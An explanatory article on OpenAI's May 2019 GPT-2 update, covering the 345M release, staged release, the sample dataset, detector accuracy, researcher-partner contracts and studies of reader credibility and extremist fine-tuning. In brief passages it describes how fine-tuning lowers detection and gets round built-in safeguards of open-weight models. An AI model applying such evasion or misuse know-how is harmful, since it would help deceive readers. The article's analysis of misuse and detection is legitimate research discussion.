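# OpenAI's May 2019 GPT-2 Update: The 345M Release and Researcher Access

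## What had OpenAI released and withheld before May 2019?

In early May 2019, OpenAI published the second-smallest of the four versions of its language model GPT-2 and offered the two largest to selected research partners. It announced this in an "interim update" at the bottom of *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the 14 February web post in which it had introduced GPT-2 and declined to publish the full model. The episode was discussed again in April 2026, when OpenAI's rival Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* pointed out that Mythos was the first system since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged too dangerous for the public.

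### The model and its weights

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its training had a single objective: given all the words so far in a passage, predict the next one. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper that accompanied the February post, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

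p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 pieces, and each factor is the probability of that piece given everything before it. GPT-2 uses the same predictions to generate text. A user supplies an opening, and the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end, and repeats this with the longer text. It can take up to 1,024 pieces into account at a time.

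OpenAI's researchers built the training text, which they named WebText, from web pages linked on Reddit. They kept only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or funny. After they removed duplicates and all Wikipedia articles, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totalling 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI did not train the model specifically to translate or answer questions, but web pages contain stray examples of both, such as a sentence that quotes a French phrase and then gives the English. Radford and colleagues suspected that a large enough model would learn some of these skills by predicting such pages. Their largest model set records on seven of eight language-modelling benchmarks without training on the benchmarks' own data.

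GPT-2's writing attracted more attention than its benchmark scores. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story featuring a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Good samples usually took a few tries. OpenAI said about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and warned of poor results on technical subjects. It also listed typical failures, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and descriptions of impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

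A model of this kind is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations in which every connection carries an adjustable number called a parameter. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the correct next word becomes more probable, and their final values are the model's weights. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, crudely describes a trained model as the result of code, data and computing power. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids most of the expense of producing the model. They can run it at once or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of texts to change its style or subject.

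Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, because anyone who downloads the file has a complete working copy that they can share, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on present-day models with public weights, makes the same point and adds that users can get round built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. Licences offer little help. OpenAI's licence for the February release asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output, but Shevlane doubts that the wording creates an enforceable obligation, and a member of OpenAI's policy team told him that nobody can in practice enforce such licences around the world. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later. This is a reason to wait when the risk is unclear, although waiting has drawbacks too, and most of the February criticism was about them.

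### Four sizes

OpenAI trained four models on WebText. The name GPT-2 at first referred only to the largest, but it soon came to refer to all four. The models are known by their approximate parameter counts: 117M, 345M, 774M and 1.5B. Some sources give different figures for the same models because OpenAI later corrected its counts. The two smallest became 124M and 355M, and documents from early 2019 list the third as 762M.

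| Model | Parameters in the February paper | Layers | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Weights in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 117 million | 12 | 46.0% | published |
| 345M | 345 million | 24 | 55.5% | withheld |
| 774M | 762 million | 36 | 60.1% | withheld |
| 1.5B | 1,542 million | 48 | 63.2% | withheld |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, using passages in which a person needs much of the preceding text to guess it. More than half of the gain between the smallest and largest models came with the first step, from 117M to 345M, which also nearly tripled the number of parameters. But the test doesn't measure how well a model can write a page of plausible news, which was what worried OpenAI. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's later report on the release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that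 larger models tend to produce coherent text more reliably. OpenAI therefore used size to decide which models to withhold.

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the 117M version of GPT-2, which was no larger than the original GPT it had released in 2018. It withheld the 345M version, which was the same size as the largest version of BERT, a language model that Google had already made public, though BERT was weaker at generating text.

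### The February decision

On 14 February OpenAI published the 117M model, the sampling code (the program that generates text from a trained model) and the technical paper. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code. Of these, the weights were the hardest for outsiders to reproduce, since the paper described how to assemble a dataset like WebText, and Shevlane notes that the public code repository contained some of the code needed for training.

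OpenAI gave four examples of what a malicious user might do with a model like the largest one:

- generate misleading news articles;
- impersonate other people online;
- automate the production of abusive or faked posts for social media;
- automate spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

People already did all of these things, but OpenAI was concerned that a program that writes fluently on any subject would make them cheaper and let one person do much more of them. The company had also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and found that it could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. Beyond that it offered little evidence, and it had no cases of misuse to report. It presented the four dangers alongside a list of benefits of about the same length, including writing assistants and better speech recognition.

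Headlines described the decision as withholding an AI "too dangerous to release", which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called overwrought. OpenAI was less certain, describing the decision as an experiment and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually need publication norms, as biologists and computer security specialists already had, and it hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a test case.

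Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff bear this out. A senior member, under the pseudonym Cameron, recalled generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport that winter and posting samples for colleagues, who grew more alarmed. Cameron also called withholding the model "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the default while the stakes were still fairly low. Cameron mentioned competition too. In January Google researchers had published a post on a related design that listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before others did. OpenAI therefore had at least two motives, caution about this model and practice for later ones, and the second would have applied even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

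OpenAI also conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work and publish the result, but it claimed that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time for discussion. How much time depended largely on the cost of reproducing the model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning group fast.ai, estimated that cost the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He started from the original GPT, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. The new model had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed eighty processors for a month. Ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each would cost around $50,000, and he doubled the figure to allow for trial and error. Shevlane later put the computing cost at between $25,000 and $50,000. On either estimate, a government or a well-funded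 company could easily afford a copy, but a student would need donated computing time.

In the post, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy publicly again in six months, in mid-August, but it gave no date for further releases and did not say that larger models would follow. Shevlane observes that this looked like a partial release until the May update made it a staged one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, criticised OpenAI for calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term comes from, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, then publishes. The EFF argued that the analogy failed because no manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to fake text and OpenAI had no plan for eventual publication.

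### The dispute

Howard's post is a good guide to the first reactions because he sympathized with both sides. He wrote that academic specialists in language processing were largely hostile. They complained that the model was mainly a bigger version of an earlier one and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate publicity. Howard agreed that there was no algorithmic leap but thought the academics had missed the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by the results, and showing that something is possible is often the hard part of developing a technology. He could not decide whether OpenAI should release the weights. Secrecy gave everyone a couple of months to prepare, but it also kept the model from people who might build defences. He thought the likeliest serious abuser was a foreign power running a disinformation campaign, which could pay for its own model.

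One of the critics' fuller arguments came from Hugh Zhang (2019), a researcher at Stanford, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that societies have to restrict the materials and knowledge behind nuclear weapons because knowing about the weapons protects nobody from fallout, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could lie, whereas Photoshop, which anyone can use, has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should spread awareness of text generation as widely as possible, and that open models do this better than research papers and also let other scientists check the results.

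He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. The unicorns in OpenAI's showpiece sample have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. But this part of his case was weakened by a mistake, because he had judged the model's unselected output from the wrong page of samples. He added a correction after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, and acknowledged that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the chosen ones than he had thought.

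Eric Zelikman (2019), a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried more about astroturfing (faking public support) than about long fake articles. Comments under news stories are short, so the model's lapses over a page of text hardly matter. He recalled the flood of fake comments sent to the US communications regulator in favour of ending net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike). Those comments were recognisable as fake because they followed almost identical templates, but a language model could write each one differently at almost no cost.

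This example shows where the comparison with Photoshop is weak. A sceptical viewer can discount one suspicious photograph, but a sceptical reader of a forum where most of the comments may be automatic has nothing else to rely on, because people communicate on the internet mainly in writing. Zelikman considered possible adaptations, such as verifying every user's identity or trusting only people one knows, and found that each would take away something valuable about the internet. Awareness alone does not resolve his objection. His own remedy was also weak. He expected a copy of the model to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and he wanted lawmakers to act before then, but few legislatures move that fast.

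The two writers were closer on practical steps than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was one. Zelikman wanted some non-profit institutions to have the full model under contract for specific research. The EFF asked for full access for academics. In a panel discussion that VentureBeat reported in February, OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said the company had already considered a partnership programme that would let vetted researchers or industry partners use the model.

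## What did the May 2019 update release, and what reasons did it give?

OpenAI listed Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, as the first author of the interim update, followed by Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Jack Clark, Amanda Askell, David Lansky, Danny Hernandez and David Luan. Radford, the lead author of the technical paper, had been first on the February list, and Brundage had been sixth of seven.

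The update almost certainly appeared on 3 or 4 May 2019, although its heading gives only the month. OpenAI wrote that its staff would be at ICLR, a machine learning conference, "next week", and ICLR opened that year on Monday 6 May. The company changed part of its public code repository, *gpt-2*, on 3 May. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, an index of posts about the company on the discussion site Hacker News, lists "OpenAI releases larger GPT-2 model" under 4 May. Packt Hub's *OpenAI: Two new versions and the output dataset of GPT-2 out!* (2019) reported the release as that day's news on 7 May, and Solaiman and colleagues once dated it to "mid-May", but the conference had already begun by then.

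| | February 2019 | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 117M | 345M added |
| Training data | withheld | 250,000 WebText documents published, the rest withheld |
| Outputs | a folder of samples from the largest model | about two million samples from all four models |
| Training code | withheld | still withheld |
| Access to 774M and 1.5B | none | offered to selected partners |
| Stated plan | discuss the strategy again in six months | staged release, with a fuller analysis at six months |

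Training code is the only row without a change, but withholding it did not prevent people from adapting the model once OpenAI had published a set of weights. According to Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019), a tutorial on retraining the models to write verse, OpenAI supplied no code for fine-tuning and declined to provide any when asked. A programmer known as nshepperd wrote a substitute, which Branwen used to retrain the 117M model on a large collection of poems from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Branwen did the same with the 345M model in May, which improved the poems further. The 345M model was just small enough to retrain on an ordinary consumer graphics card.

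### A plan or a new description?

OpenAI defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to give people time to examine the models, discuss their possible effects on society, and assess the impact of each release before the next one. The 117M model was the first step, and OpenAI called the 345M model "the next step in our staged release strategy".

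OpenAI wrote in the February text that it was "only releasing a much smaller version" and did not use the term "staged release". In its code repository notes before the May update, OpenAI left slightly more room for further releases, writing that it had released only the smallest model "for now" and was still considering releasing the larger ones. It did not promise more releases or mention an order, a waiting period or a test that a model would have to pass.

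According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI "revised its stance" on withholding the model in May and moved to what it called a staged release. But when OpenAI published the 1.5B model in November, it said it had kept to its "original staged release plan", which suggests the plan had not changed.

The documents fit the magazine's reading better, though "revised" may overstate the change. In February, OpenAI had not ruled out further releases, and its staff had talked about a possible partnership programme. They may also have privately discussed a series of releases, but nobody outside the company could have known of one, and critics such as the EFF were complaining about that. It seems most likely that OpenAI decided on a series of releases in May and then described the February release as part of it.

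The point came up again in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution". OpenAI said it had at first withheld the model because of worries about malicious use, and contrasted this with iterative deployment, its later practice of putting systems into use one after another and learning from each. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused the company of "rewriting history", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The Decoder summarised his argument that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment in spirit. Brundage was not a neutral witness, since he was first author of the update, but his account matches what OpenAI wrote in May. It matches the February post less well, because OpenAI had not yet told anyone that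 there would be a second step.

In May, OpenAI still did not commit to release dates for the 774M and 1.5B models, although Zhang had asked for a date in February. It hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would give it "the confidence to publish larger models in a timely manner". It promised to share a fuller analysis and its rules of thumb for release decisions at the six-month mark in August.

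### The case for releasing 345M

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing 345M. It said the model carried a higher risk of misuse than 117M but a "substantially lower" risk than 1.5B. It also argued that many actors could already train a system as capable as 345M, so withholding it would achieve little.

The claim about relative risk depends on how easily each model produces coherent text. OpenAI conceded that 345M was better at this than 117M but judged it worse than 1.5B. The benchmark results in the February paper agree with that order. Radford and colleagues compared each model with the previous record on ten measures. The 117M model beat the record on four, 345M on five, 774M on eight and 1.5B on nine. By this count, 345M was much closer to 117M, which was already public, than to the two models OpenAI withheld, although LAMBADA accuracy improved most between 117M and 345M. None of these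 tests measures how useful a model is to a spammer or a propagandist, so they support the order of the risks but don't show that the risk from 345M was "substantially" lower than that from 1.5B.

The word "ease" matters here because a person can make up for a weaker model by discarding its failures. Suppose that 1.5B writes a usable article in one of every two attempts, roughly what OpenAI reported for familiar subjects, and 345M in one of every ten (an invented figure). Someone who reads every draft then needs ten attempts on average instead of two, which would slow a propaganda office with paid staff but not stop it. An automatic system that posts every draft would publish nine bad articles for every good one. The smaller model's weakness therefore protects much more against unattended mass production than against patient people. OpenAI listed the role of humans in producing text among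 the factors it had considered.

The claim that others could train an equivalent model was plausible in May 2019. The method behind Howard's February estimate implies that a model with about three times as many parameters as the original GPT would need twenty-four graphics processors for a month, at a cost of about $16,000, excluding failed attempts. This figure is rough because the method doesn't account for GPT-2's larger training set, but many university departments and small companies could have paid several times as much.

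It is harder to say how much follows from this. OpenAI had already conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce even the 1.5B model, and it had withheld that model anyway. So the possibility of replication cannot have been decisive alone, and what mattered was how many groups could do it and how soon they would publish. OpenAI wrote of "many actors" without naming or counting them. The argument also works better for some abusers than for others. A government that can train its own model gains almost nothing from a free download. A fraudster with a laptop and no training budget gains a great deal, and that person would have had to wait until somebody else both trained a similar model and gave it away. (Several groups did reproduce GPT-2 over the following months, though not all of them published the result.)

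OpenAI listed these factors in its decision:

- how easily various users could generate coherent text with each size of model;
- the role of humans in the process of generating text;
- how likely others were to replicate and publish the models, and when;
- evidence of actual use, together with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe;
- proofs of concept, such as the generator of Amazon reviews that OpenAI had described in February;
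- how strong the demand was for beneficial uses;
- the views of stakeholders and experts.

OpenAI did not give a weight, threshold or measurement for any of the factors it listed, and said it remained uncertain about some. A reader can't tell from the list why it released 345M but not 774M, or what finding would have changed either decision. Strong demand from researchers, for example, would have counted in favour of all four sizes. OpenAI could reasonably have answered that numbers for such factors would have been made up, and that experts may share suspicions about criminals only if they stay unpublished. But it could have published some of what it knew without either problem, such as how many attempts each model needed to produce a good sample, or how many groups it believed were close to a replication.

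### How large the 345M model is

OpenAI wrote in its repository notes that it had corrected the model's parameter count from 345M to 355M because its original counts were wrong "due to an error". Readers can check the new figure using the published design.

GPT-2 is a transformer, a kind of neural network built from a stack of identical layers. At every layer, the network represents each word piece as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each layer has an attention component, which lets the model draw on earlier words, and a feed-forward component, which then processes each position separately. The attention component uses four d × d tables of parameters and the feed-forward component uses two d × 4d tables, for a total of 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters per layer.

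Radford and colleagues give this model 24 layers and a width of 1,024:

24 × 12 × 1,024² ≈ 302.0 million

The model also needs embeddings, the tables that turn its input into lists of numbers. One table has a row for each of the 50,257 pieces in the vocabulary and another has a row for each of the 1,024 positions in the text:

(50,257 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 52.5 million

The sum is 354.5 million, and small correction terms in each layer bring it to 354.8 million, which rounds to 355M. The same calculation gives 124 million for the smallest model, which has 12 layers and a width of 768.

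OpenAI did not explain the error, but somebody may have counted the parameters using the older vocabulary, which OpenAI had enlarged for GPT-2. The old figure is too low by about 9.8 million for the medium model and about 7.4 million for the small one. Each gap is close to the number of parameters in the embeddings for 9,600 vocabulary pieces.

### Two million samples

Along with the weights, OpenAI published a large collection of text that its models had generated. In the repository notes, OpenAI presented this collection as a way for researchers to study the larger models, which they could not download.

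The collection covers all four sizes, and OpenAI sampled each model both with plain sampling and with top-k truncation. In plain sampling, the program picks each next word piece at random, according to the probabilities that the model assigns. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of very unlikely pieces, and over a long passage the program will sometimes pick one and derail the text. Top-k truncation prevents this by limiting the choice at each step to the k most probable pieces, 40 in this case. People who wanted good prose from GPT-2 commonly used some form of truncation.

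OpenAI released eight sets of samples, one for each combination of four models and two settings. Each set has 250,000 samples for training a detector and another 10,000 for checking and testing it, so the eight sets contain slightly over two million samples. OpenAI also released a smaller set from a version of the 1.5B model that it had fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews.

OpenAI also released 250,000 documents from WebText, about 3% of the dataset. These came from the test set, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Researchers could therefore compare the models' writing with human writing from the same sources, which makes a detector less likely to succeed merely by noticing a difference in subject. They still could not inspect the training text. OpenAI gave a contact address for people who found their own work in WebText and wanted it removed.

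Researchers can count words in a fixed collection of outputs, look for bias in it or use it to train a detector, but they cannot use it to see how the model continues a new prompt. They also cannot use it to find out how the 1.5B model behaves after fine-tuning on, say, extremist pamphlets. Fine-tuning required the model's weights, which OpenAI offered only to partners.

### Detecting the output

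OpenAI used the collection for a first test of whether software could tell GPT-2's writing from human writing. Its main detector was deliberately simple, a starting point for others to beat. It looks at which words and which pairs of neighbouring words a document contains, and gives each a score, roughly:

score = (occurrences in this document) × log(all documents / documents containing it)

The logarithm reduces the score of words like "the", which appear everywhere and give little information about a particular text. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learns from labelled examples how strongly each word or pair indicates a machine or a human author. It adds up the evidence and converts the total into a probability. The detector does not take meaning into account, so the absurdity of a sentence about a fire burning under water does not affect its result.

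OpenAI reported these accuracies for the word-frequency detector. Each comparison had equal numbers of human-written and generated documents, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Plain sampling | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 117M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 345M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

With plain sampling, the 345M model's text was no harder to detect than the 117M model's, but detection accuracy dropped by almost twelve points at 774M. This is probably the best numerical support for OpenAI's decision in May to release the 345M model publicly but not the larger ones, though OpenAI did not name ease of detection among the factors in its decision. The support is limited because the gap nearly vanishes with top-k truncation, which people who want readable text more typically use.

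Limiting the program to the 40 most likely next pieces of text can make its prose smoother, but it also makes the text easier to detect, by 6 to 18 points at every model size. OpenAI traced part of the difference to names. A particular surname is seldom among those 40 pieces, so the program uses too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, which can be detected by counting words.

The detector's accuracy was about 15% lower on passages of 500 characters, a long paragraph, and most of the comments and posts that worried Zelikman are no longer than that. Accuracy also fell, from 92.7% to 70.2%, on top-k output from the model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. OpenAI attributed about half of that drop to the reviews being short, which leaves around eleven percentage points for the change of style. Anyone who downloaded the 345M weights could fine-tune them in the same way, and OpenAI acknowledged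 some evidence that adversaries could evade detection by doing so.

Even 95% accuracy is of limited use when most writing is human, because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. On a forum with 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds catches 95 of the generated posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so only about one flagged post in six is machine-written. In its August follow-up, OpenAI estimated that a detector in actual use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

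OpenAI also tried a detector that used GPT-2 itself. The model calculates the probability of a whole text, and the detector labels the text according to whether that probability is above or below a cut-off. Which side of the cut-off indicates machine-written text depends on the sampling method. Text from plain sampling tends to be less probable than human writing because it occasionally includes very unlikely words, while top-k text tends to be more probable because it uses only the likeliest words. This detector was right 81.8% of the time on top-k output, well below the word counter's results. On top-k samples of the fine-tuned reviews, however, OpenAI reported that it was more accurate than the word counter, at 76.2% against 70.2%.

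The probability test is also relevant to Howard's worry that secrecy would keep the best tools from people building defences. When the largest model's text was generated with top-k sampling, the test detected it as well using the smallest GPT-2 as using the largest, so a defender using this method lost nothing by having only the public weights. With plain sampling, the test worked better with larger models, so the weights OpenAI withheld would have helped.

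## Who received the larger models, on what terms, and what did they find?

In May, OpenAI offered its two largest models, 774M and 1.5B, only to selected partners, though anyone could download its sample collection. The company wrote that it was forming partnerships with academic institutions, non-profits and industry labs, and sharing the models for research on detecting their output, analysing and reducing their bias, and how people might misuse them. It expected the partnerships to be "a key input to our decision-making on larger models", along with its own analysis, talks with outsiders and observation of how people used the models already released. Researchers, and organisations that large language models might affect, could contact OpenAI through an online form.

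Most of this is no longer on OpenAI's website. The paragraphs headed "Partnerships" appear in the Wayback Machine's February 2023 copy of the post but not in copies stored in 2026, although the update's opening lines still mention partnership-based sharing and the two larger models. The missing paragraphs date from the original update, since Packt Hub reported on 7 May 2019, in nearly the same words, that OpenAI was looking for partnerships with academic institutions, non-profits and industry labs.

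### Four partners

OpenAI announced four partners in August.

| Partner | Subject | Results in OpenAI's November 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell University | How readily people believe disinformation written by language models | Two studies of readers |
| Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) | How terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online | A first study of fine-tuning and detection |
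| University of Oregon | "Bias probes", prompts designed to bring out a model's biases | None, work in progress |
| University of Texas at Austin | Whether statistical detectors still work after fine-tuning on specialised text, and whether a detector for one language model works on another | None, work in progress |

All four are academic institutions, although the May offer also included industry. Solaiman and colleagues described the negotiations as extensive and thanked every prospective partner "regardless of whether we ended up partnering", so some of the talks apparently did not lead to partnerships.

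OpenAI gave access in two ways, and a partner could have both. It could hand over the model under a non-commercial contract, or it could provide a secure sampling interface, which let the partner generate text without holding a copy of the model. An interface is enough to study how readers react to generated articles, but not to fine-tune the model. It is also much safer for the developer, who can close it at any time. OpenAI did not publish which partners had which form of access.

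### The contract

OpenAI published the agreement in August so that other organisations could adapt it. It granted a free licence for internal research on language processing, for a fixed evaluation period. According to the summary by Solaiman and colleagues, a partner had to:

- use the model only for approved purposes, which an exhibit to the contract set out for each partner;
- keep the model from third parties, make no commercial use of it, and publish no derivative works without permission;
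- update OpenAI on the research every four weeks and deliver a written report at the end;
- send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher;
- obtain OpenAI's written approval before publishing, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds;
- accept unlimited liability, while OpenAI's own liability was "significantly limited".

Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' written notice.

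The limits on use and copying address the risk that the weights leak. Unlimited liability gives a university a strong reason to guard the file, though it may also have deterred some universities. The publication rule addresses the risk that a thorough paper on how to use GPT-2 for propaganda, or how to get its output past a detector, could also serve as a manual. The 30-day delay is modest by the standards of academic publishing.

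OpenAI's power to block papers on safety grounds limits the partners' independence. As the summary is worded, OpenAI could not block a paper merely because it was embarrassing or undercut the company's release plans. But the summary does not define safety grounds or provide for an outside arbiter, and in this field an embarrassing result will often be dangerous too. Suppose a partner found an easy way to make the 1.5B model produce convincing fraud. OpenAI would have a good safety reason to withhold the details. If it was about to publish the model, it would also have a bad reason, protecting its release plans, and an outsider could not tell which had prevailed.

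OpenAI also had influence beyond the veto. It chose the partners, approved their uses of the model, heard from them every month and could withdraw access at a month's notice. Some partners worked closely with OpenAI. Five researchers from the Cornell and Middlebury projects co-authored OpenAI's own report, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI co-authored the Cornell group's journal article. That article, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), disclosed Brundage's employment at OpenAI and the non-disclosure agreement under which the group had early access to GPT-2. It also disclosed that Sarah Kreps, the Cornell political scientist who led the work, had paid for it from her own research funds.

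None of this shows that OpenAI suppressed or softened anything. The first Cornell results were inconvenient for a company planning further releases, yet in August OpenAI cited them among the findings that made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". A partner under contract could also learn more about the 1.5B model than an outsider who could publish freely but had only the sample collection. The terms therefore seem reasonable for a few months' research on an unreleased model. They would be a poor basis for a release decision that relied on partners' findings alone, because OpenAI could block the publication of evidence about its own decision.

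Solaiman and colleagues raised other problems with the arrangement. The first was that it was hard to scale, because every agreement took detailed negotiation and they had found no approach that would suit everybody. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, citing genomic data sharing as a precedent.

More partners would mean a higher chance of a hack or a leak, however, and that chance grows quickly. If each partner had a 2% chance of losing control of the weights (an invented figure), and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

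1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8% with four partners

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% with fifty partners

A scheme with hundreds of vetted researchers would probably have to give them access through interfaces, which would rule out some of the most needed research.

Solaiman and colleagues were also concerned about fairness. Large models cost so much to train that researchers without big computing budgets depend on the models' owners for access, and private sharing gives the selected researchers a head start. They wrote that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with limited resources, and that developers should avoid conflicts of interest in commercial settings. OpenAI was already in a commercial setting. VentureBeat noted in its August report on the partnerships that the company had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

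### Cornell: do readers believe it?

Kreps and her collaborator Miles McCain ran an early study with hand-picked articles and a later one with unselected articles, so the two sets of results are not interchangeable.

In the early study, GPT-2 continued the opening of a New York Times article and a person chose the most readable results, to imitate a propaganda office whose staff discard the failures. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. In November, Solaiman and colleagues gave figures by model, about 66% for 345M and around 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the result for real articles. They described the selection in one note as the best three or four of 20 outputs and in another as the best two or three of 25, so it is unclear how strict it was.

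The early percentages recorded whether readers found an article credible, and a person can find an article credible without considering who or what wrote it. MIT Technology Review therefore went a little too far when it said readers believed GPT-2's articles to be genuine news nearly as often as those of the Times.

Hand-picking stories hides much of the difference between the models, so the follow-up study, from October 2019, used stories that no one had selected by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the 345M, 774M and 1.5B models, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 respondents per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and each respondent read one story.

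Respondents rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three answers and rescaled the sum, which can range from 3 to 12, to run from 1 to 10. This is equivalent to

credibility = believability + accuracy + clarity − 2

| Model | Mean credibility, 1 to 10 | Average answer per question, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 345M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
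| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The 345M model scored significantly lower than the other two. The difference between 774M and 1.5B was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. They also thought the 1.5B model's best stories were better, since 38 of its 200 readers gave a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for 774M. In samples of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance.

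Respondents' comments help explain why the averages are so close. Many people could not follow a logical thread through the story. One reader of a 345M story objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but another found a story by the same model "very well researched". Several called their story fake news, but none suggested that it had no human author. Accuracy varied more with model size than believability or clarity did, but believability mattered more to readers, who tended to explain mistakes away. Kreps and McCain also observed in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that people noticed errors of grammar or fact and still concluded that the story was authentic.

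The follow-up supports OpenAI's view in May that 345M carried less risk of misuse than 1.5B. Kreps and McCain did not test 117M, so the study offers no comparison with that model. Whether the risk was "substantially" lower is debatable, because 0.84 points on the ten-point scale is little more than a quarter of a point per question. The study better supports OpenAI's choice of 345M as the largest model to release publicly in May. About three-quarters of the improvement came between 345M and 774M, much as the May detection tests had shown the sharpest drop there under plain sampling.

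OpenAI had none of this evidence when it released 345M. The Times published the cargo ship article on 21 May 2019, more than two weeks after the release. The follow-up also came too late for the August release of 774M, so it could have informed only the November decision about 1.5B.

The study has other limits too:

- All 900 stories grew from one sentence about one foreign policy event, on which few readers could check the details. A local story or a health claim might give different results.
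- The respondents were more often female, more Democratic and better educated than the US population. Kreps and McCain suspected that such readers would be quicker to spot errors, in which case the general public would find the stories more credible than these scores suggest.
- Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another, beginning with 345M, so a change in the news about North Korea or in who was taking surveys could have affected the comparison.
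- They reported no score for a human-written article in the follow-up, so a reader cannot tell how far 6.91 is from ordinary journalism.

The harm disinformation does also depends on more than its credibility. In the journal article, Kreps and colleagues described three experiments, which compared generated text with an original story, tested the effect of partisanship, and compared model sizes. They found that people were largely unable to tell generated text from human text, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Kreps and McCain pointed out for Brookings that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread much of the misinformation around the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench existing attitudes, not change them. The finding is therefore only somewhat reassuring, because an experiment that measures changes in opinion would miss that effect.

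### Middlebury: fine-tuning on extremist writing

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four extremist ideologies, producing one model for each, and examined whether the output matched the ideology of its sources. Because they had no good way to score ideology directly, they compared characteristic vocabulary and checked whether software could sort the texts into four groups by topic. The models quickly learned their sources' vocabulary, and their output was mostly consistent, although one model sometimes produced text supporting the position it was supposed to oppose.

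This is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning can produce text that sounds like a given movement, but much weaker evidence that the text would recruit anybody. The researchers planned a survey of experts and lay readers and a closer analysis by linguists, but had completed neither when OpenAI published its November report. Their account also omits the size of the model they used, so it is unclear whether the study depended on weights the public lacked.

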